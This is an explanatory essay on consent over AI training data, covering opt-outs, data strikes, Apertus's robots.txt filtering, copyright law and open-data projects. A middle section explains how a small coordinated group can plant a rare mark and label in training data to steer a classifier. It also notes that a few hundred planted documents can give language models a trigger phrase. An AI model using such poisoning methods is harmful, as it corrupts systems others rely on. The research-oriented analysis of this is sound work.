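One interviewee, referred to as Sabrina, is a researcher and a volunteer moderator of an online community. She knew that AI companies used the community's posts, but her only way to object was to leave people she cared about. She said her fellow moderators rarely thought about the issue. Staying is therefore weak evidence that someone consents.

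The interviewees disagreed about how hard it would be to ask users for permission. Maddie, a researcher who trains models on public data, said that she could not contact every author, but that platforms could let each user opt in or out. Sabrina thought that platforms already knew how to do this but had no legal reason to. Another interviewee, a clinician paid to label therapy sessions for an AI company, was happy to contribute. She knew the purpose and could turn down sessions that were too distressing.

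The study does not show how many Reddit or Stack Overflow users would withdraw, because the team recruited through research groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, where people are unusually likely to have thought about AI. Its claim about uninformed contributors is also an inference, because the researchers did not tell a group of them about training and record what they chose. A platform could find out by offering a random sample of its users a working opt-out.

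### Why Stack Overflow's users stopped posting

Meanwhile, most of Stack Overflow's users have stopped asking questions there. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly totals:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

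The figures leave out deleted questions. Older months have had more time to lose questions this way, so the real decline is probably steeper.

Questions on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 7% a year between the peak and ChatGPT's release, and by about 71% a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference, because Stack Overflow had other problems. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) also blames strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users' questions were closed or downvoted. Driving away newcomers can speed up a site's decline as its older members leave.

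In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs made a better comparison, between Stack Overflow and two other groups of sites: Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where the chatbot was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early decline. It is weaker evidence about the years since, because chatbots have become better at mathematics and more widely available in Russia and China. AI is probably still the main cause, given how quickly the decline accelerated, but nobody has measured its exact share.

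The studies differ on who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. A later University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Experts may have stayed longer at first. Some may also have left because of the data sales, but counting departures cannot separate that effect from the effect of chatbots.

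In response to reports of the site's death, Stack Overflow's head of community said that its knowledge had not disappeared and that people had changed how they reach it (Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026)). That is a fair point about the archive of more than 24 million questions, but at September's rate the site would gain fewer than 12,000 questions a year, about 0.05% of the archive. Programmers now ask chatbots many of their questions in private, where only the AI company can learn from them.

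### Data strikes and data leverage

The programmers who stopped posting were withholding training data, but they had not organised or made any demands. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data to make a company's models worse until it agrees to change something. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such strikes against recommender systems in 2019 and concluded that they could be effective, though organisers would face difficult trade-offs.

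Vincent and colleagues later used the term "data leverage" for the power people have over a company because its models depend on their data. Besides going on strike, people can give their data to a competitor or alter what they contribute.

A strike against a large language model would need many people. If a model's avoidable error is proportional to *D*^−0.1, where *D* is the amount of training text, removing 1% of the text would raise the error by about 0.1%, and removing half would raise it by about 7%. This calculation treats all text as interchangeable, which it isn't. If 50 programmers write nearly all the public advice about a new piece of software, they could damage a model's knowledge of it much more than this calculation suggests. Strikers also cannot take back copies that a developer already has.

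Another problem for strikers is that people who don't join still share the benefits of success. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model this with a benefit *S*, which is at most 1, a cost *c* of joining, and the fraction γ of the benefit that outsiders receive anyway. Joining is worthwhile only if *S* − *c* is greater than γ*S*, so *S* must exceed *c*/(1 − γ). If *c* is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, *S* must be above 0.4. If outsiders get 90%, *S* would have to be above 2, which is impossible. A Reddit protest that won better terms for everyone would be close to the second case, so users would need a reason to join besides their own gain.

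### How a small group can steer a classifier

Hardt and colleagues' main result concerns people who keep contributing but coordinate what they contribute. The group's target is a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each input, such as a skill to a résumé. Members add an unusual mark to their résumés and give all of those résumés the label they want the program to associate with the mark. If this works, the program will later give that label to other résumés with the mark. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

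| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | The group's share of the training data | 0.01 |
| *x* | An input, such as a résumé | |
| *g*(*x*) | The same input with the mark added | |
| *y*\* | The label the group wants | |
| *P*₀ | The distribution of ordinary, unaltered data | |
| *P*\* | The distribution of the group's altered data | |
| ξ | The share of ordinary data that already has the mark | 0.001 |
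| *f* | The trained classifier | |
| *S*(α) | The probability that *f* gives *y*\* to *g*(*x*), for a random ordinary *x* | At least 0.901 |

Suppose there are a million documents. The group supplies 10,000, all with the mark and the label *y*\*. Of the other 990,000, 990 (0.1%) have the mark by chance. In the worst case, all 990 have a different label.

The result assumes an ideal classifier that knows how often each label goes with each exact input and picks the most common label. Outsiders can therefore override the group's label on a marked input only by supplying at least as many examples of it as the group did. With 990 documents, they can match at most 990 of the group's 10,000, or 9.9%. Later inputs to which people add the mark follow the same distribution as the group's documents, so the classifier gives at least 90.1% of them the label *y*\*.

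The general proof follows the same reasoning:

1. The training data is a mixture, α*P*\* + (1 − α)*P*₀.
2. For a marked input *x*, the label *y*\* has a share of at least α*P*\*(*x*) of the training data. Any other label has at most (1 − α)*P*₀(*x*).
3. Let *r*(*x*) be the second amount divided by the first. The classifier must choose *y*\* whenever *r*(*x*) is below 1, so it can fail only where *r*(*x*) is at least 1.
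4. Since *r*(*x*) is never negative, the probability of failure cannot exceed its average over the group's marked inputs. In that average *P*\*(*x*) cancels, leaving (1 − α)/α times the total of *P*₀(*x*) over all marked inputs, which is ξ.

This gives the bound:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

In the example, that is 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%. *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result in this form. Hardt and colleagues' original version also multiplies ξ by Δ, the largest lead that another label has over *y*\* on any marked input in the ordinary data. The simpler form assumes the worst case, Δ = 1. If Δ were 0.5, the guarantee would rise to about 95%.

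The mark has to be rare. If it appeared in 1% of ordinary data, the theorem would guarantee the same group a success rate of only 1%, though the group might do better in practice.

Group members must also be able to choose the label. If they can only mark documents that already have the label *y*\*, the bound becomes 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(*p*α)) × ξ, where *p* is the lowest probability of *y*\* for any ordinary input. The guarantee falls from 90% when *p* is 0.5 to 10% when *p* is 0.1.

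Real classifiers are imperfect, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out an error in the part of the original proof that covers them. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part in August 2024, and the ideal case above is unaffected.

They also tested the idea on a small language model trained on 25,000 freelancers' résumés to recognise skills. The mark was an unusual dash inserted after every 20 words. When the group could also change the labels, it reliably controlled the predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the data. When it could change only the text, it needed to mark about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill. That was enough to get the skill onto the model's list of predictions, but not reliably to the top.

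### Coordinating against a chatbot

Later research accounts for group members who misunderstand their instructions or use the wrong mark. In some of the cases tested in *Sync or Sink* (2025), poor coordination reduced a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups acting at once, but it still deals with classifiers. The theorem does not directly cover chatbots, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels.

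The required share of the data is also much harder to reach for a chatbot. One percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens. If each member wrote a million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels, the group would need 100,000 people. A developer might then remove their posts as near-copies or for containing strange marks, and post-training could weaken whatever the model had learned from the rest.

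A group with a narrower aim might need less than 1% of the corpus. Researchers have used a few hundred planted documents to train language models to react to a rare phrase. Changing how a chatbot discusses a common subject is much harder, because the group's posts would compete with everything else people have written about it.

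## Apertus and the right to keep web pages out of training

A website owner can refuse AI training without organising anyone else by naming the unwelcome crawlers in the site's robots.txt file. Crawlers that follow the file stop copying the site's pages, but the file only affects future visits. Developers usually train on many years of crawls, so a page that Common Crawl copied in 2015 can end up in a new model even if its owner now refuses.

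Apertus is a language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its makers applied site owners' current opt-outs from AI training to pages from earlier years, and published the code for doing so.

### Applying current refusals to old pages

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the procedure:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each had contributed to two large collections, one in English and one in other languages, and took the top million from each.
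2. In January 2025 they fetched the robots.txt file of every listed domain that was still online.
3. They checked whether the file blocked any of 11 AI-related crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, or blocked all crawlers at once.
4. If it did, they deleted the blocked material from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

A beekeeper who blocked GPTBot in December 2024 would have had her 2015 pages removed too, but only if her site was large enough to make the list. The Apertus team kept a site's pages if it could not find a robots.txt file, so she could not have refused if she had let her domain lapse. If someone else had then bought the domain, the treatment of her old pages would have depended on the new owner's file.

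The team interpreted refusals broadly. Of the English documents they counted as refused, 82% came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and 64% from sites that blocked Common Crawl's, CCBot. Since the text had come through Common Crawl, the team could have honoured only the CCBot refusals and kept more than a third of those documents. They did not assume that owners who had blocked only OpenAI would be happy to help a public Swiss model, though some might have been.

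The main English collection shrank from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens, a loss of about 8%. The multilingual collection shrank from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, or about 4%, mostly in the larger European languages. For computer code, the team used a collection from which programmers could ask to have their work removed.

The Apertus developers also tried to stop the model from reciting the pages they kept. They left about 2% of tokens out of the training error. Whether a token was skipped depended on the 50 tokens before it, so identical passages had the same tokens skipped each time, and the model was never trained to predict those tokens there. This largely prevented recitation, even of passages that appeared 128 times. However, a reprint with small changes can have different tokens skipped, and the method does not help an author who objects to any use of her work.

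Text from sites that opted out may also have reached Apertus indirectly. In the last stage of post-training, the team used answers generated by Llama and Qwen models, whose developers have not published their training data. Those models may well have learned from sites that the team excluded.

### How well Apertus performed

The table compares Apertus with other pretrained models available in 2025. The first two columns show averages over several tests, and the third shows scores on a test of everyday cause and effect in several languages.

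| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

Apertus was competitive at language understanding, especially outside English, but weaker at recalling facts. Qwen scored higher even on questions about Switzerland, 72.7% to 60.2%. All four are now far behind the leading models.

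The comparison does not show that refusals caused the gap, because the models also differed in their other data, their size and their training methods. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was too low for the 70B version. Measuring the effect of refusals requires two models that differ only in whether their developers honored them.

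### Do opt-outs make models worse?

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Apertus, trained such a pair of models. Both had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in English. One corpus included sites that had refused AI crawlers by January 2025, and the other left them out. The model trained without those sites averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, against 42.5% for the other. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused crawlers, the average was 42.6%.

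These models were too small to show much about lost knowledge. Both scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. On another test, the model trained on less data scored five points higher, probably by chance. Larger models learn more from each page and could lose more when pages are missing, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

Their second experiment found that excluding the refusing sites weakened the model in medicine. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and continued training it on another 100 billion. Adding back nine refusing medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back ten news sites raised one news-related score by 1.3 points and lowered another by 0.5, which looks like noise. But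 the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only 1 billion, so the amount of text may have mattered more than the subject.

On this evidence, opt-outs had little effect on small models' general abilities in early 2025 but may have reduced their specialist knowledge. This supports developers who want to honour refusals, since they appear to lose little by doing so. It is less encouraging for publishers who hope to bargain by refusing, because a developer whose models do almost as well without their pages has little reason to pay for them.

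Little is lost by excluding sites that refused, partly because other sites republish the same text. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents in the corpus shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. After the team removed every site that had refused, including the newspaper's own, 0.267% still did. One Times article, about a Google quantum computing laboratory, remained in the corpus as a copy from another website.

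### What robots.txt can and cannot express

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading websites. Rules under an asterisk in the file apply to every crawler that the file does not name.

A site's operator writes its robots.txt file, and the people who wrote its pages may want something else. A Reddit user cannot edit Reddit's file. A site may also refuse crawlers when its authors allow reuse. The medical sites that refuse crawlers in Fan and colleagues' study include BioMed Central, a scientific publisher whose authors mostly use licences that let anyone reuse their articles.

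Refusals are even harder to find for images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions extracted from Common Crawl. A photographer's page often loads its pictures from a storage company's servers. CommonPool lists the image's address on that server but not the page it appeared on, so anyone who checks for a refusal will find the storage company's file and terms and may never learn what the photographer wanted.

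The file also makes owners block crawlers by name, though most care about how their pages are used. Blocking CCBot keeps pages away from AI developers who rely on Common Crawl, but also from academics who use it to study the web. An owner has to know each crawler's name, and a new company may use one that nobody has listed. Google and Apple offer a partial solution with Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, which are names an owner can block to refuse AI training while staying in search results, rather than separate crawlers. In 2025 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, began drafting a common vocabulary for such preferences, so that an owner could refuse training by all companies with one line.

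Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and the official standard, published in 2022, states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. A site can enforce a refusal by blocking a crawler's connection, though a crawler can disguise itself. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. This protects owners who have never heard of GPTBot, but it also makes a block weaker evidence of what an owner wants.

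### How many sites refuse

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, carried out the first large audit of refusals. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues checked 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training corpora. By April 2024, after restrictions had risen rapidly for a year, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, one of the three corpora, and over 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so many owners objected in legal text that crawlers do not read.

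Fan and colleagues put the loss in April 2024 at 5% to 7% for all three corpora. Their own figure for January 2025 is 8%, the same as for Apertus's English data. This is only weak evidence of growth because the studies used different corpora. The history of individual sites is clearer evidence. Of the 20 sites whose removal lost Fan and colleagues the most documents, hardly any blocked an AI crawler before mid-2023, but within a year many were blocking several.

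Lee and colleagues found more objections to the use of images, but they had to look in several places:

- **Terms of service.** Of the English-captioned images from the 50 largest sources, 60% came from hosts whose terms prohibit scraping. Most of these terms do not mention AI, and many belong to storage companies, so the figure is a poor measure of how many photographers object to training.
- **Copyright notices.** About 2.6% of the English-captioned images had one in the caption, in the picture or in the file's hidden data, which suggests about 122 million in the whole collection.
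- **Watermarks.** The researchers looked at 955 images and found watermarks on 106. Software did much worse at this, partly because it mistook other writing in a picture for a watermark.

CommonPool also shows how a website's refusal can fail to keep its images out of a dataset. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, yet about 314,000 images in the smaller sample that the team checked came from hosts that now block it completely. The team suspects that these hosts added the block after CCBot had already visited. CommonPool still lists the images' addresses, and people download the images with software that does not identify itself as CCBot, so the block does not apply to them.

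### The law in the EU, the UK and the US

Refusals have the most legal force in the EU. The 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of lawfully accessible works, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the rightsholder objects, so a university in the EU might not have had to honour the refusals that the Apertus team did.

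A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, tested these rules by suing LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures to compile an image dataset. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 because of the research exception, and lost again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court held that the ban on automated copying in his photo agency's terms had not been machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the directive's protection for developers did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

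The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they train them, to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, so a small site may not appear. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

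An author in the EU should therefore state her refusal in machine-readable form, in robots.txt and in her pages' metadata. If she publishes on someone else's platform, she has to ask the platform to do it. She can also complain to the developer. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to obey robots.txt and to appoint someone to receive complaints.

In the UK she does not need to refuse, because copyright law permits text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. A company that copies her work in Britain to train a commercial model needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, but it backed away after protests from musicians and writers.

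Most large models are trained abroad, which makes it difficult to bring claims over training in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, and Getty later received permission to appeal. Authors who can prove copying in Britain may claim up to £10,000 in a small claims court for intellectual property, but the UK has no equivalent of the EU's public summary of training data to help them find out whether their work was used.

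The United States has no statutory opt-out, and whether a developer needs permission depends on fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, although, as Lee and colleagues point out, claims about pirated copies survived. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Robots.txt has little legal weight of its own. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is also hearing the New York Times case, ruled that ignoring it does not count as breaking a technical lock, and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

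The most useful step for an American author is to register her copyright. She generally cannot sue without registration, and if she registers early enough, she can claim damages without proving a financial loss. The Anthropic settlement covered only registered books. Registering a blog with hundreds of short posts is a chore that few people will undertake.

### What the public and AI practitioners think

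Many people want a stricter rule than an opt-out. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and industry professionals whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

The sample was not representative. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site in 2025, and most respondents lived in Europe. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Still, a random sample would have to look very different to reverse a margin of 90% to 4%. Even among practitioners, most objected to a common practice in their own field. The survey does not show how much people would give up for consent, such as whether they would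 accept a worse chatbot or a higher price. Over half of the public respondents used chatbots in their free time, so objecting to how companies collect data did not stop people from using them.

### CC Signals

Individual refusal lets an owner either allow training or forbid it, but some owners would prefer to allow it in return for something. In June 2025 Creative Commons, the nonprofit that wrote the licence on Wikipedia's text, proposed a system for this called CC Signals. The people who maintain a collection would attach a machine-readable statement of what they expect from AI developers. All four proposed signals include a request for credit, and three of them each add one further request: support for the collection itself, support for shared resources more broadly, or openness of the resulting AI system.

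Creative Commons hoped that signals would establish a norm, like citation in academic work. It chose them over a new licence because a licence only matters where the law requires permission, and training may not require permission under fair use. However, a company willing to ignore robots.txt can ignore a signal as well. Scholars cite each other partly because their colleagues notice when they don't, but outsiders can rarely see what a company trained on. Signals might have more force in the EU, where a court could treat one as a reservation of rights that the developer can lift by meeting the signal's conditions.

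Critics also objected that the draft had no signal for refusing training outright, which made it look like an invitation to train. This matters less for website owners, who can still refuse through robots.txt, than for people whose work sits in someone else's collection. The organisation that runs the collection chooses the signal, and contributors have no separate way to refuse. Giving credit would also be as hard as it is for Wikipedia articles.

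### Consent assemblies

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose that a randomly chosen group decide on everyone's behalf. They argue that individual consent fails because few people read the notices, and because one person's data often reveals something about others. A photograph, for example, may show people who have no account on the site that hosts it.

The proposed process follows the citizens' assembly, which Ireland used before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. A company or regulator would request a decision about one purpose, such as training image generators. The organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then select 30 to 200 members from those who volunteered so that the group resembled the population. Members would hear from the company and from independent experts, discuss the purpose with a neutral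 facilitator, and then accept it, reject it or set conditions on it. Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward.

Kyi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for pictures that their users uploaded years ago. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before image generators existed, and the platforms cannot trace everyone in the pictures. The national data protection authority convenes an assembly of users and non-users, and a second one of women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed these groups. The assembly refuses, on the grounds that people could not have agreed to a use they could not foresee. Kyi and colleagues wrote this ending themselves, so it does not show what a real assembly would decide.

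The proposal addresses a weakness of opt-outs, which protect only people who know about them and have somewhere to record them. Kyi and colleagues concede that it would reduce individual autonomy, take time and give companies a new body to manipulate. They suggest letting people opt out of the collective decision and having a regulator or privacy group run the assembly. But the opt-out brings back the original problem, because a platform that cannot find the people in its pictures to ask them also cannot find them to honour their refusals.

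The 75% threshold can also produce a deadlock. If 60% of members want to refuse and 40% want to accept, neither side reaches it, and the outcome depends on whether the company may train in the meantime. Kyi and colleagues do not settle this. They also allow a company to request a new assembly after a refusal, but a single acceptance could put the pictures into a model permanently.

Regulators and companies could also reject a recommendation if they explained why. By Arnstein's standard, that makes the assembly a careful form of consultation. To give it real power, legislators would have to make its refusals binding. They would also have to reconcile its approvals with copyright, since a group of strangers cannot ordinarily license a photographer's work.

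## BigScience and BigCode, two open projects that shared the choice of data

BigScience was an open research workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022 and produced BLOOM, a language model that anyone could download. Its successor, BigCode, trained models that write code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, supported BigScience and led BigCode with the software company ServiceNow. Both projects gave outsiders some say over the training corpus. BigScience invited speakers of many languages to choose sources before training began, while BigCode published its corpus and let programmers withdraw their code from it.

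### How speakers chose BLOOM's sources

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, report that participants chose the sources of 62% of the text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection drawn from Common Crawl. The team added it partly because the chosen sources fell about a third short of what the model needed.

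The organisers began with eight of the most widely spoken languages. They then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a rule that let any three participants fluent in another language add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing.

In late 2021 BigScience held public online events with partners such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. Participants filled in a form for each newspaper, book collection or dataset they proposed, stating its language, owner and licence, and whether it was likely to contain personal details. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 41 people submitted anything. Of the 11 who answered a survey, most had heard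 of the events through BigScience or its partners. Three had proposed sources in almost all the target languages, though they did not know most of those languages. The events were open to anyone but mainly reached researchers who were already involved.

Participants also nominated websites, which the team looked up in 18 Common Crawl releases instead of crawling them. Of the 614 sites, 48 weren't in those releases, so a site that a speaker had chosen could be missing from the corpus.

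Speakers set the filters that cleaned the OSCAR text in 13 languages. One filter removed pages with too few function words, such as "the" and "of", because pages written to attract search engines are often strings of keywords. Another counted words typical of pornographic spam. Speakers listed these words for their own language, and the team asked them to avoid general words about sex and to let some spam through rather than delete pages that weren't spam. A tool showed them what each setting would remove. Together the filters removed 5% of the Basque documents, 17% of the English ones and 49% of the Bengali ones.

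BigScience used OSCAR text in a language only if a speaker of that language had set the filters. This kept out text that nobody on the project could judge, but it also meant that BigScience used no OSCAR text in sub-Saharan African languages.

| Part of ROOTS | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| English | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 16.2% |
| French | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 10.9% |
| 13 programming languages | 10.8% |
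| 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa | 0.03% |

Those 22 languages are almost half of the 46, but together they have only about 0.43 gigabytes. Basque, with fewer than a million speakers, has 2.4 gigabytes. Speakers can only nominate what somebody has already written and digitised. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on larger digital sources over-represents privileged voices.

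Speakers could nominate a source, such as a newspaper's website, without consulting the people who wrote its text. Much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, an existing collection of web pages. Laurençon and colleagues concede that finding the individual writers of crawled text and asking for their consent is nearly impossible.

### A plan for governing the data

BigScience's data governance group proposed a way for people to keep some control after collection. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, divide the work that a developer usually does alone:

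| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share material they wrote or that describes them |
| Providers | Supply the material, as a newspaper or archive might |
| Hosts | Store it and control access |
| Modellers | Train on it under the host's conditions |
| Stewardship organisation | Brings the others together and offers standard contracts |

Suppose a newspaper supplies its archive to a national library, which acts as host, and a man finds his home address in an old article. He asks the library to remove it. If his claim is valid, the library deletes the address from its copy. Developers who use the archive have agreed not to pass copies on, and their contracts may require them to fetch a fresh version at fixed intervals, which would eventually remove the address from their copies too. The plan would place hosts around the world, so that he could deal with one that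 uses his language and operates under his legal system.

The system works only if the host knows who has a copy of the data, so Jernite and colleagues rule out unrestricted downloads. That is a drawback for an open project. Researchers can't exactly repeat an experiment if part of its data is no longer available.

BigScience carried out only part of this plan. It sought permission from some providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in processing so it could handle each under its own terms. It released 223 of the corpus's 498 components, holding back the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with their owners. Researchers could apply to study the full corpus. But BigScience never set up the international organisation meant to connect hosts, providers and rights-holders.

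BigScience's main obstacle was time. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience* that the rules should have come before the search for sources, but the project had a fixed slot on a French public supercomputer and had to do both at once. BigScience also never became a legal entity, so it could not pay contributors or buy licences. Over 1,200 people registered, and at least 365 contributed to the released work. Participants aimed to decide by consensus, though Hugging Face often had to commit its own resources when a deadline approached.

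### How BigCode built The Stack

BigCode's corpus, The Stack, came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, compiled a list of 221 million repositories and downloaded the 137 million they could still reach. For 26 million of these, the owner had chosen a licence through GitHub's menu. The team ran a program to search the others for licence text. Overall, the team found no licence for about 82% of the repositories.

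The team kept only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. This reduced the code in 30 programming languages from 29 terabytes to 3.1 terabytes. If the same file appeared in several repositories, one permissive licence was enough to keep it, so the dataset could include code that someone had copied into a permissively licensed project without the right to do so.

The first version also mistakenly included some code under weaker "copyleft" licences, and BigCode later removed it. Copyleft licences work like Wikipedia's share-alike condition, and many programmers who use them argue that AI models trained on their code violate the terms. In ROOTS, a software bug had limited the GitHub code to projects under the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence.

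*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) states that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, because a model cannot reliably credit the code it learned from. Yet the most common licence in The Stack, the permissive MIT licence, requires anyone who copies the code to keep its copyright notice. BigCode left downloaders to comply with such terms and offered a search tool for checking whether a model's output matched code in the corpus.

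Restricting the corpus to permissive licences made small models somewhat worse. Kocetkov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on Python code and gave them 164 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed the tests. With near-copies removed, the model trained on permissive code solved 37%, and the one trained on code under any licence or none solved 44%. The permissive corpus was also much smaller, which probably explains much of the gap. Removing near-copies from the permissive corpus had raised the score from 27% to 37%, a larger change than the 7-point gap between the two models.

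### Finding and withdrawing code

In November 2022 BigCode launched "Am I in The Stack", a website where programmers can enter a GitHub username and see which of its repositories the corpus contains. To withdraw them, the owner files a request through the same GitHub account, which proves she controls the repositories. BigCode then deletes them from the next version and keeps a record so they stay out of later ones.

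Few people used the process at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes BigCode's first model, reports nine requests covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these because they lacked a permissive licence, so it removed the other 138, or about one for every million it had downloaded. But hardly anyone had had a chance to ask, because The Stack appeared on 27 October 2022 and the cut-off for requests came soon after. *SantaCoder* gives the cut-off as 31 October, while BigCode's paper *The Stack* gives 15 November, the day the lookup tool launched. By the next cut-off, in February 2023, 44 people had withdrawn. Requests on GitHub later passed 1,700.

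Some of those who left wanted BigCode to ask permission first, and some thought it unfair to use their work without payment. Others worried about legal liability if a model reproduced their code, or thought the code was too bad to learn from.

BigCode also removed personal details without being asked. Programmers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in public code, and a model could repeat them. BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers a total of $39,000, about $28 each, to mark names, email addresses, passwords and similar details in 12,000 code samples. It trained a detector on these labels and used it to mask such details before training its main model, StarCoder. The detector scored 90% on a measure that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of details it finds. If both shares were 90%, it would still miss one detail in ten. BigCode did not pay programmers for the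 use of their code.

### What a withdrawal achieves

Withdrawing code from The Stack changes what later downloaders receive. The Stack's terms also require earlier downloaders to move to the newest version, but BigCode does not control their copies, and by May 2023 people had downloaded the corpus 50,200 times. Jernite and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by ruling out free downloads.

Withdrawing code from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from a trained model as an unsolved technical problem. In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer called arborelia complained that the lookup tool listed her code as removed from version 2.1 of the dataset, while Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on it.

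A removal request covers only repositories that the programmer owns, but permissive licences let other people put the same code in their own repositories. Copying is common, and nearly 39% of the files in the first version of The Stack were near-copies of others. Deleting a repository from GitHub may not help either, because version 2 used an independent archive of public code, and BigCode warns that it may include repositories that GitHub no longer has.

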